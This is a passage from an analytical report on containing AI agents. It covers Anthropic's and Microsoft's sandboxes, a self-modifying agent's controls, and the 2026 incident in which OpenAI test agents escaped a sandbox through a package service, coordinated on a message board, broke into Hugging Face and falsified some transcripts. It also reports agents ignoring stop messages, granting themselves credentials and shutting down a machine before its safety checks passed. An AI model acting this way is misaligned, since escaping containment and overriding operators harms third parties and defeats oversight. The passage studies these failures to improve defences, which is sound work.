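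The block rate shows that the panel did not approve everything, but it is much weaker evidence that the panel prevented harm. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code, so some of the blocked edits may have been fine. The rate also does not measure how many bad edits got through. Someone other than the agent and its reviewing models would have to inspect a random sample of approved and blocked changes to find out.

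Hope also kept a register of recurring failures, which had reached 40 types and 659 recurrences. The agent is supposed to use it to fix the cause of each type of error instead of each instance. The register makes the deployment easier to study, but without a comparison agent it is hard to say whether 659 recurrences is a lot for a program of 175,755 lines that handled more than 222,000 public messages. Models cost about $110,600, or nearly $700 a day.

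These are the builders' own figures for a single lineage. A second copy of Ouroboros with the same controls but different users might have accumulated quite different edits. Razzhigaev and colleagues list the single lineage as a limitation.

Ouroboros also achieved the best reported results at the time on two benchmarks. With Claude Opus 5, it completed 86.7 percent of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, after the researchers excluded a success that had relied on an unintended shortcut. It scored 90.7 percent on OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents on operating a computer. But the researchers ran every benchmark on frozen copies with self-modification switched off, and Hope belongs to a separate lineage. The scores therefore show that the harness is capable, but not that Hope's edits made it better or that the controls hold while an agent is editing itself.

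### Stopping the agent

An operator stops Ouroboros by sending a command on a private channel. The supervisor reads the command before the agent does and ends every process the agent has started, so the shutdown does not depend on the model's compliance.

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent connected to her email to ask before acting. In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction when it condensed its context, then tried to delete her emails despite repeated messages telling it to stop. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's account, in which she could not stop the agent from her phone and ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Ending the process on the machine worked because, unlike her messages, it did not rely on the agent to interpret text.

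Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded episode in which Hope resisted a shutdown. They do not report how often an operator tried to shut it down, so there could have been dozens of uneventful stops or hardly any. The shutdown command's location in the supervisor is better evidence that the owner can stop Hope. As long as the agent cannot edit the supervisor, the owner can stop it without knowing how it would respond.

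### A deleted working copy and files on the desktop

At one point, nearly everything in a working copy of the code disappeared before its changes were committed. Version control can restore only committed changes, so such a loss may be permanent. In this case, a rescue mechanism already in the program activated before an operator reset the system. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not explain what caused the deletion.

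They took it as an argument for keeping the agent's recovery code separate from the operator's authority. The agent may keep improving the code that preserves its work, but the supervisor must always be able to halt, replace or roll back the agent. Rescue code that runs before a reset helps when it saves files, but a later version might delay the reset, so the supervisor should not have to wait for the code to finish.

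Rolling back the code may also leave some of the agent's behaviour unchanged. *Layered Mutability* (2026) warns that restoring an earlier instruction file may not undo memories the agent formed under the newer one. The April desktop edition stores memory in a different folder from the version-controlled code, so restoring old code alone does not restore old memory. By August, Hope had 227 megabytes of published memory files. An owner would have to check more of that memory the longer a bad edit stayed active.

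The clearest boundary failures happened in benchmark runs, not in Hope. In early runs of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the agent inherited access to the operator's home folder. When it retried a task, it could leave files on the operator's real desktop instead of in the test folder. The developers gave later runs their own isolated folders. During development for the OSWorld benchmark, resetting a virtual machine changed its address, but the agent kept using the old one, so parallel runs could act on each other's machines. The developers now publish and verify the new address after every reset.

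Neither failure required a self-edit or an attacker, and a review panel for code changes would have had no reason to examine either. Razzhigaev and colleagues concede that fully isolating the file system requires a stronger sandbox than a convention about which folders to use. *Ouroboros and the Self-Developing Agent* (2026), a practitioner's commentary that compares Ouroboros with OpenAI's Codex CLI, similarly concludes that isolation enforced by the operating system, together with human review of changes to the governing files, is stronger than the agent's review of itself. An operating-system sandbox without access to the home folder would have blocked the writes to the desktop, regardless of how the agent had identified the folder.

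## Sandboxes in commercial agent products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how a company isolates agents used by ordinary customers. It covers claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code; Claude Code, a programming agent; and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The post divides the risk from an agent into the chance that it does something harmful and the most damage it could do. Better training has reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows with every new permission. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which Anthropic would have refused to do a year earlier.

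### From approvals to boundaries

When Claude Code launched, it could read files without asking but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93 percent of these requests. The company also reports that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew, which is known as approval fatigue. The 93 percent figure does not prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless. But users who approve requests out of habit are a poor safeguard against a rare harmful one.

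Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often. This kind of supervision works only while the user can follow what the agent is doing, which gets harder as commands become more complicated and several agents work at once.

Anthropic therefore added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Commands inside it can read files and write to the project folder, but they have no network access by default. These limits hold whatever a command does, so Claude Code can run most commands without asking the user, and permission requests fell by 84 percent.

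Anthropic's other response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks actions. By Anthropic's figures, it misses about 17 percent of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted and blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands. If the wrongful blocks were independent, a job with 100 harmless commands would have about a one-in-three chance of being interrupted at least once (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). This may partly explain why auto mode blocked so many harmless runs in one of the Tether tests.

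A judge that reads only the text of a command also lacks information about what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing systems, including auto mode, on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. The harm occurred in at least 35.3 percent of the tasks with each of the six systems, and in 7.8 percent with the researchers' own system, which tries out each command first, as Tether does, but has a model judge the result. The test used an OpenAI model as auto mode's judge, so it is stronger evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic sells.

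Judging intent does not help when the user requests the harmful action. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Limits on which files the agent can read and where it can send data would have stopped the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

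### Three designs

Anthropic chooses how to isolate an agent based on how well its users can be expected to judge the agent's commands. A developer can usually read a command and decide whether it is safe, but most office workers cannot, so Cowork needs a boundary that does not depend on their approval.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Main cost | What could grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
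| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | No lasting workspace and no access to files on the user's computer | Nothing on the user's side |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | The user has to understand commands | A process outside the sandbox, which decides for each command whether to apply it |
| Cowork, first version | A virtual machine on the user's computer, which also ran the agent's main loop | A slow start, and no working agent if the machine failed to start | Nothing |

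A component that can grant exceptions is a weak point because an attacker may be able to influence it. In Claude Code, planted instructions or a tired user's click can lead the outer process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no process that could do this.

Anthropic later moved Cowork's main loop out of the virtual machine so that the agent could still respond and help with repairs when the virtual machine failed. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the code the agent runs is still inside the virtual machine. It also moved locally installed add-on tools to the user's computer, partly because some of them need to work with other programs there. As a result, the virtual machine no longer contains everything the agent can use. Administrators now decide which of these tools to allow, much as they would with any other software.

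A virtual machine is a simulated computer, called the guest, that has its own operating system and runs on a real computer, called the host. Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms. The guest's kernel enforces four of them, so a program that took full control of the guest could disable them. The other two are outside that kernel. Code in the guest has no direct access to the host's memory or settings and can only send requests through channels the host provides. The host can refuse those requests even if every program in the guest is malicious.

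That protection also depends on how much the host shares with the guest. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that in July 2026 the security firm Accomplish AI showed that Cowork could reach files elsewhere on a Mac by combining a Linux flaw with the way the virtual machine shared the Mac's file system. A control outside the guest can therefore fail to contain it even if the control stays intact. Anthropic issued no specific patch, but Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not consider a separate finding about Cowork on Windows a security issue, because an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the user's computer.

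### Failures and repairs

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code with a similar cause. A project folder can contain settings for the agent, and Claude Code processed these before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Opening a malicious project could therefore run its author's commands. Anthropic changed the program so that it reads and applies a project's settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder, so the trust prompt now acts as an activation gate for those settings.

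A different failure involved Cowork's egress control, which restricts where the agent can send data. The list of approved destinations included Anthropic's service, because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could lead the agent to upload the user's files to somebody else's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's access token, so uploads to other accounts now fail.

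Anthropic concluded that approving a destination grants every function available there. Let *D* be the set of approved destinations and *F*(*d*) the set of functions that destination *d* offers. The owner has then permitted

⋃ *F*(*d*), taken over all *d* in *D*,

which may be far more than the owner had in mind. If one approved service offers file storage, messaging and payments, the agent can use all three. The permission also grows whenever the service adds a function, even though the list stays the same. The owner therefore has to specify the operation and the account as well as the address.

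The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. It therefore probably would not survive a full compromise of the virtual machine, unlike the controls on the host.

Anthropic concluded that established isolation tools held in all three products, while parts it had built itself failed. *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes another such failure, a flaw in Claude Code's own network filter.

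The pattern is plausible, but the two kinds of parts had different jobs. In the upload case, the filter correctly applied a rule that was too broad. A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, has no rule about whose account may receive a file, so it could not have failed in the same way. The July finding also involved a flaw in Linux, which is among the most established software. Using mature tools for isolation is still good advice, but owners have to write the rules specific to their product themselves, and those rules need the most careful review.

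Isolation also created a problem for security teams, because the software many companies install on employees' computers to detect suspicious activity cannot monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A team may learn from the logs what left the company, but too late to stop the transfer.

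### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in companies' cloud systems and can make changes to fix them. Microsoft's *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, a post of August 2026, describes how the company moved control from the model into the surrounding runtime after a year in production. The first version ran the harness, the agent's code and the credentials on one machine. The post describes four incidents that led to the new design, none of which involved an attacker:

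| What the agent did | Boundary that failed | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained a new login for itself when its temporary one expired | The agent could read the harness's code and save credentials | Moved the harness and credentials out of the agent's reach |
| Sent a test image to a public text-recognition service | Outgoing traffic was unrestricted | Blocked unapproved destinations from outside the agent's machine |
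| Saved a customer's secret in memory, with a note never to use it | Nothing removed secrets from what the model read | Began internal trials of a filter |
| Shut down a virtual machine after only three of five safety checks | The approval rule did not cover the route the agent used | Required approval for every change and began work on a risk check |

The agent's code now runs in its own small virtual machine, while the model's reasoning and the harness run elsewhere. When a tool in the virtual machine needs to log in somewhere, it receives a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy outside the machine exchanges the placeholder for the credential when the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A placeholder for adding code to one project would not work for another project on the same site. These limits are much narrower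 than a list of approved destinations, and they directly address the problem Anthropic found.

The agent serves whole teams, so Microsoft also had to prevent people from using it to do things they were not allowed to do themselves. Before the model starts reasoning, the user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available. The agent can never expand the user's authority, although the environment can restrict it.

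These measures would not have prevented the fourth incident, because the agent was authorized to shut down virtual machines. When the logging service failed after the third of five checks, the agent relied on its memory of a similar case in which shutting down had been safe. "Never shut down a machine until all five checks have succeeded" is a safety property, and a state machine could enforce it if the fixed layer recorded the results of the checks. Microsoft is building a more general guard outside the agent that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is. It could handle situations that no rule covers, but it would not be a deterministic check.

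Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of the design. Until it is ready, people must approve every change in production, and the system blocks deletions. That is a safe starting point, but it brings back the risk of approval fatigue. Microsoft also reports that it recently closed two gaps. One let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different channel, and the other let an add-on tool expand what it did after the owner had approved it.

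Microsoft's documentation differs from the post on two points. The post says the system blocks outgoing traffic by default, but Microsoft's June network guide lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode and recommends it only for short-term development and testing. The August post may describe a newer version. The post also says real credentials never enter the virtual machine, but Microsoft's security overview says in one place that a separate service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, which runs inside the virtual machine. An owner should check both points before relying on them.

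### Outside assessments

Both companies are describing their own products and chose which failures to publish. The independent developer Willison praised Anthropic's post because sandbox products rarely come with enough documentation for him to know how far to trust them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found public documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for only 9 of 30 widely used agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories.

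Documented protections may also be off by default. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 programming agents for ten kinds of security mechanism. It confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had a mechanism, but in 109 of these the user has to turn it on. For 112 of the 400 agent-mechanism pairs, it could not determine whether the agent had the mechanism, mostly because evidence was missing.

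Users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it covers only commands and the programs they start. The agent's file-editing tools, add-on tool servers and some other programs run outside it. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files of credentials, unless the user forbids it. Claude can also ask to retry a command outside the sandbox, unless a strict mode is turned on. An owner who wants containment has to choose the stricter options and should set them centrally, because the layer that administrators manage is the only layer of control that users cannot unset, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

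Zhu, Huang and colleagues also tested six agents with individual settings on and off. The tasks combined ordinary programming work with planted material that encouraged harmful actions. One set of checks measured whether the work was right, and another whether the harm had occurred. Claude Code's results were:

| Setting | Harm checks met, off | Harm checks met, on | Work checks met, off | Work checks met, on |
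|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything automatically | 43.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Block the network | 100% | 0% | 93.6% | 65.5% |
| Block listed commands | 40.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Treat the project as untrusted | 66.7% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Restrict file locations | 97.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 85.6% |

The researchers ran every agent with GLM-5.2 instead of its usual model, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about Claude, and the differences between rates are more informative. Blocking the network prevented all the harm but also much of the work. Of the 162 work checks the six agents lost this way, 161 required a network connection. An owner could recover much of that work by approving a few destinations, but would then have to consider everything those destinations offer.

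Restricting file locations made no difference in Claude Code, although a similar setting in OpenAI's Codex CLI reduced the harm from 100 percent to zero. The restriction in Claude Code may not have covered every way of reaching the files. The University of Vermont warns that Claude Code's file tools and its commands reach the same files through different layers of control, and that a rule for one may not cover the other.

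There is less independent evidence about Azure SRE Agent. *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories*, a post on the consultant's blog msandbu (2026), reports that an agent's sub-agents can have different approval modes but share one identity. Giving a sub-agent a narrower job therefore does not by itself restrict what it can access.

### What persists between sessions

Agents in these products modify themselves mostly by changing stored notes, rules and settings. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of agents' source code, reports that Gemini CLI can add to its own instruction file and that Cline, another programming agent, can create rule files. Both load this material into the instructions for later sessions. Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions and combines them. *Bad Memory* (2026) calls this process a self-modification loop, which lets the agent learn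 but also gives attackers a target.

Azure SRE Agent keeps memory files and summaries of what worked in earlier investigations. According to Microsoft's security overview, the agent discards raw query results, but a summary can still influence it long after the underlying data is gone.

Persistent memory reduces the benefit of starting each session in a clean sandbox. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, can access a settings folder on the user's computer, so deleting the machine would not delete the folder's contents. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions in memory, instruction files or the saved state of a scheduled agent return every time the agent starts. It expects to need classifiers that inspect this material at the start of a session. These would help but would miss some cases, as auto mode does.

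Two of Microsoft's four incidents, the saved secret and the early shutdown, show that memory can cause trouble without an attacker. If memory is shared, a junior employee could also teach the agent a habit that later affects an administrator's session. To address this, Microsoft's design uses the user's role to limit which memories the agent can read or change. Ordinary code can reliably check a user's role, but not whether an authorized user has taught the agent something wrong.

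An agent's settings are easier to protect than its notes. The agent rarely needs to change the files that define its commands, helper agents and tool connections, so Anthropic's sandbox software blocks writes to several of these files by default. The agent does need to write notes to learn from its work, so the fixed layer must instead limit the actions the agent takes based on them.

Memory is harder to repair than code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that removing a malicious skill leaves behind what it wrote in the agent's instruction files, and that the agent cannot tell those entries from the user's own. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, notes that programming agents work on code with a full version history but do not use that history for their memory. One remedy is a protected store of earlier file versions, such as Exo's.

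## Sandbox failures at AI laboratories in 2026

AI laboratories need stronger sandboxes than companies that sell finished agents, because they run models still in training and sometimes turn off safeguards to measure what a model can do. In July 2026, agents escaped a sandbox at OpenAI during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No one had told them to do either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

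### What the sandbox was supposed to guarantee

OpenAI's technical report describes a research environment that gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. The controls were meant to prevent unauthorized outgoing traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and let staff trace network activity to a model. In most tests, the agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another.

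Agents that write software need to install packages of existing code. To keep the agents' sandboxes from contacting public package sites directly, OpenAI ran an internal service, Artifactory, that fetched packages for them. The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes this service as the agents' only permitted network exit. Artifactory had its own internet access, and many agents shared one copy of it and one login, so it linked every sandbox to the internet and to the other sandboxes.

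The agents' isolation from one another and from the internet failed for different reasons. The agents first used the service to leave notes for one another, with the permissions OpenAI had given them. They did not need to exploit a flaw in the code, which was enforcing the wrong rules. They later reached the internet by exploiting errors in the service's code, some of them previously unknown.

On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it at first, but they made an exception for the package service, and the agent got out through that. As with the approved destinations in Claude Cowork, permission to use a service turned out to include everything the service could do.

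### Eight weeks of warnings

The first signs appeared in May, during training runs that had nothing to do with hacking. An agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download, and it tried unsuccessfully to get internet access through the package service. The main events after that were:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes in the package service | None reported |
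| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team observed some of this and some of the messages | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and added restrictions |
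| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet a day later | None until 19 July |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert led to an investigation | OpenAI began stopping the tests, informed Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement |

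The first serious response came about 40 days after the internal team's observation, and OpenAI began stopping the tests two weeks after that. The company says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand how important the communication was. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

People or monitoring tools had therefore detected the problem at least twice before anyone acted. Part of the decision to act did not need human judgement. "Halt any run that reaches the internet without permission" is a safety property, and ordinary code could have enforced it in May if it had been able to observe the traffic leaving the package service and match it to a run. The rule would have stopped a lot of training, which may be one reason laboratories leave such decisions to people.

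### How many agents took part

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed this figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

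OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small share joined in. But at this scale, a sandbox has to hold nearly every time. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be about 86 percent (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). The chances were not independent in July, because agents shared what they found. More than 50 agents were using the main message board within a few hours of its first message.

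Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most agents already had the expected answer but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

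The investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that one of these helpers had taken part in the attack. The researchers do not think it deceived them, but they cannot confirm this. They found small falsifications by the agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, which supports the rule that an agent must not be able to alter its logs.

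### Access to the machines underneath

The later events inside OpenAI matter more for the idea of a fixed layer than the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a computer cluster that supported virtual machines for research. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents changed evaluation settings on its own systems.

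A fixed layer's trusted computing base includes the machines it runs on. An agent with administrator access to those machines may be able to edit the rules, reset a spending total or replace the monitor, even if every permission inside its sandbox is still correct. The guarantees for FORGE, Tether and Exo assume that this has not happened. If an agent replaces the monitor, a proof about the original code is still valid but does not apply to the program now running.

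Sabin reports that the agents could read the monitoring credentials, but does not report that they used them to turn monitoring off. An owner who discovers such access still has to check whether the controls have been changed, and cannot rely on the compromised machines for that check. It is safer to run the monitor on separate machines, under accounts that the agent's cluster cannot use, and to compare its code and rules regularly with a copy stored elsewhere.

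### Lasting changes without self-editing

The incident is only indirect evidence about self-modifying agents, because these agents were not mainly rewriting their own code. An activation gate for harness changes would have had little to inspect. But what the agents learned outlasted individual runs in two ways.

The message board gave the agents a shared memory, which the harness did not provide. Agents left notes for their own later use or to ask for help, and other agents found the notes and built on them. The notes also led some of those other agents to stop working on their own tasks and begin collecting access and information for the group.

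The internal model also learned from agents' own behaviour during training, which OpenAI controlled. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and weaknesses over a training run that contributed to the model, and that some of this behaviour earned rewards. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the hacking tests.

This made the incident harder to undo. Taking down the package service in early July also cleared the message board, but agents had built a new one by 8 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents used a model that had been trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. Deleting the notes did not reverse that training. OpenAI later quarantined the model's weights, which is closer to the rollback that a self-modifying agent would need.

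### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first round of changes. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It began requiring stronger sandboxes for any code a model writes, removed some shared services and reduced the number of accounts with standing privileges. It also redesigned the network so that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet, which addresses the failure of the package service.

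OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which relies on models' judgement. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within a further 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

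In a second pause soon afterwards, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Green writes that an agent had contacted a remote chatbot. The episode shows that one round of repairs had not closed every route to the internet, but the new controls did not necessarily fail, since OpenAI had still been moving workloads into its new environments in August.

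During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for structured documentation of a training run's safety and argues that developers should have to produce it before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would follow the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are organized arguments from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability may bring behaviour that the earlier evidence did not cover.

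OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. This rule is simpler than letting agents use one approved service, because any outside traffic is a violation and nobody has to decide which traffic is legitimate. The drawback is that OpenAI has to put everything a task needs inside the environment beforehand.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company's strongest models, which continually test the new boundaries, found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. They thus found weaknesses in all the main kinds of isolation that had failed in July. Learning this from its own tests is much better for a company than learning it from an intrusion at another company, but the results also show that removing the permitted route does not remove every route.

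The last main change is a central stop command. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system connected to every research workload in which a model produces output. The system can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room goes down, whereas Auto GCAS and the airline gates fail open.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. Under the August targets for alerts and staff review, more than an hour could pass between the first sign of a serious violation and the halt. An automatic response is faster because it doesn't wait for a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November changes, says that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

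### Are better sandboxes enough?

According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Green includes Google among the developers with such incidents. People who work on security and AI safety disagree about what these failures have in common.

Some attribute the failures mainly to poor engineering. Alderson, a software engineer who had warned about badly configured sandboxes in January, expected ordinary users to have this problem and was surprised to find it at the leading laboratories. He thinks it may reflect their approach to security. He says they have treated safety largely as a question of what a model is willing to do, rather than what it can reach.

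The details from July strongly support this view. Many agents shared one login and one service, and staff let a test continue after tracing an alert to it. Green criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the service without repairing a flaw in the Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* makes a related point about containers, which share the host computer's kernel and so are secure only if that kernel has no exploitable flaws. Engineers knew about this weakness long before language models existed.

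Docker's *17,600 Actions* calls agent security a systems problem and advises owners to limit each credential to one operation, require explicit authorization for external or destructive actions, and check sequences of actions as well as single ones. Docker sells container software and has an interest in this conclusion, but the advice agrees with what Microsoft and Anthropic learned from their products. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, separates whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In OpenAI's package service, for example, the agents needed permission to download packages, but they did not need to leave files where other agents could read them.

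The opposing view is that capable agents will find flaws in any sandbox that is practical to use. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing the test environment is a "losing battle". She argues that even if a company strengthens its sandboxes, its agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look for the remaining flaws. She wants developers to train models that are not motivated to cheat, with rules that apply to every company.

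In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says that ordinary virtual machines will not contain AI agents. He cites a test by the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many exposed parts to contain an agent skilled at hacking. This claim is narrower than Cotra's because it does not rule out machines built specifically for containment. OpenAI's October tests are better evidence for her view, since its agents escaped virtual machines that the company had already hardened.

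OpenAI has moved towards this position. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) had complained in August, in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, that the company still thought the problem was "mostly prosaic".

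A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) says the incidents show that even the leading laboratories cannot guarantee a model's alignment in every situation. Monitoring can partly compensate, but the monitors are also models and can make mistakes.

Green, who describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments, partly agrees with each side. Like the engineers, he is scathing about OpenAI's security work. But he points out that agents were still getting out in September, after two months of repairs, and that the known events may be a small fraction of the total. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green stresses that agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behaviour through a shared cache. He expects that email or shared documents could carry instructions between people's personal agents in the same way. Stronger sandboxes would not prevent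 this if the agents still have to exchange messages to do their work.

The engineers have the better argument about July. Nobody could have patched an unknown flaw, but a flaw in the package service would not have given agents internet access if the service had not been connected to the internet. Cotra's argument is mainly about later, stronger agents, and the September and October findings make it plausible. An owner can accept both arguments by building the sandbox as well as known practice allows and still planning for an agent to escape.

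Incident reports are poor evidence of how much protection a good sandbox provides, because they describe failures and leave out most of the successes. METR's analysis includes only agents that used the message board. Of the many thousands that did not, some may have tried to escape and failed, while others may never have tried. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how often the sandbox stopped an escape attempt. Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks in a better-built sandbox either, so the claim that one would have contained them is an untested engineering judgement, though it may be a reasonable one.

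Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is the inability to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. OpenAI's continual tests could help if the company published how many attempts its agents made against each boundary, how much computing power they used and how often they succeeded.
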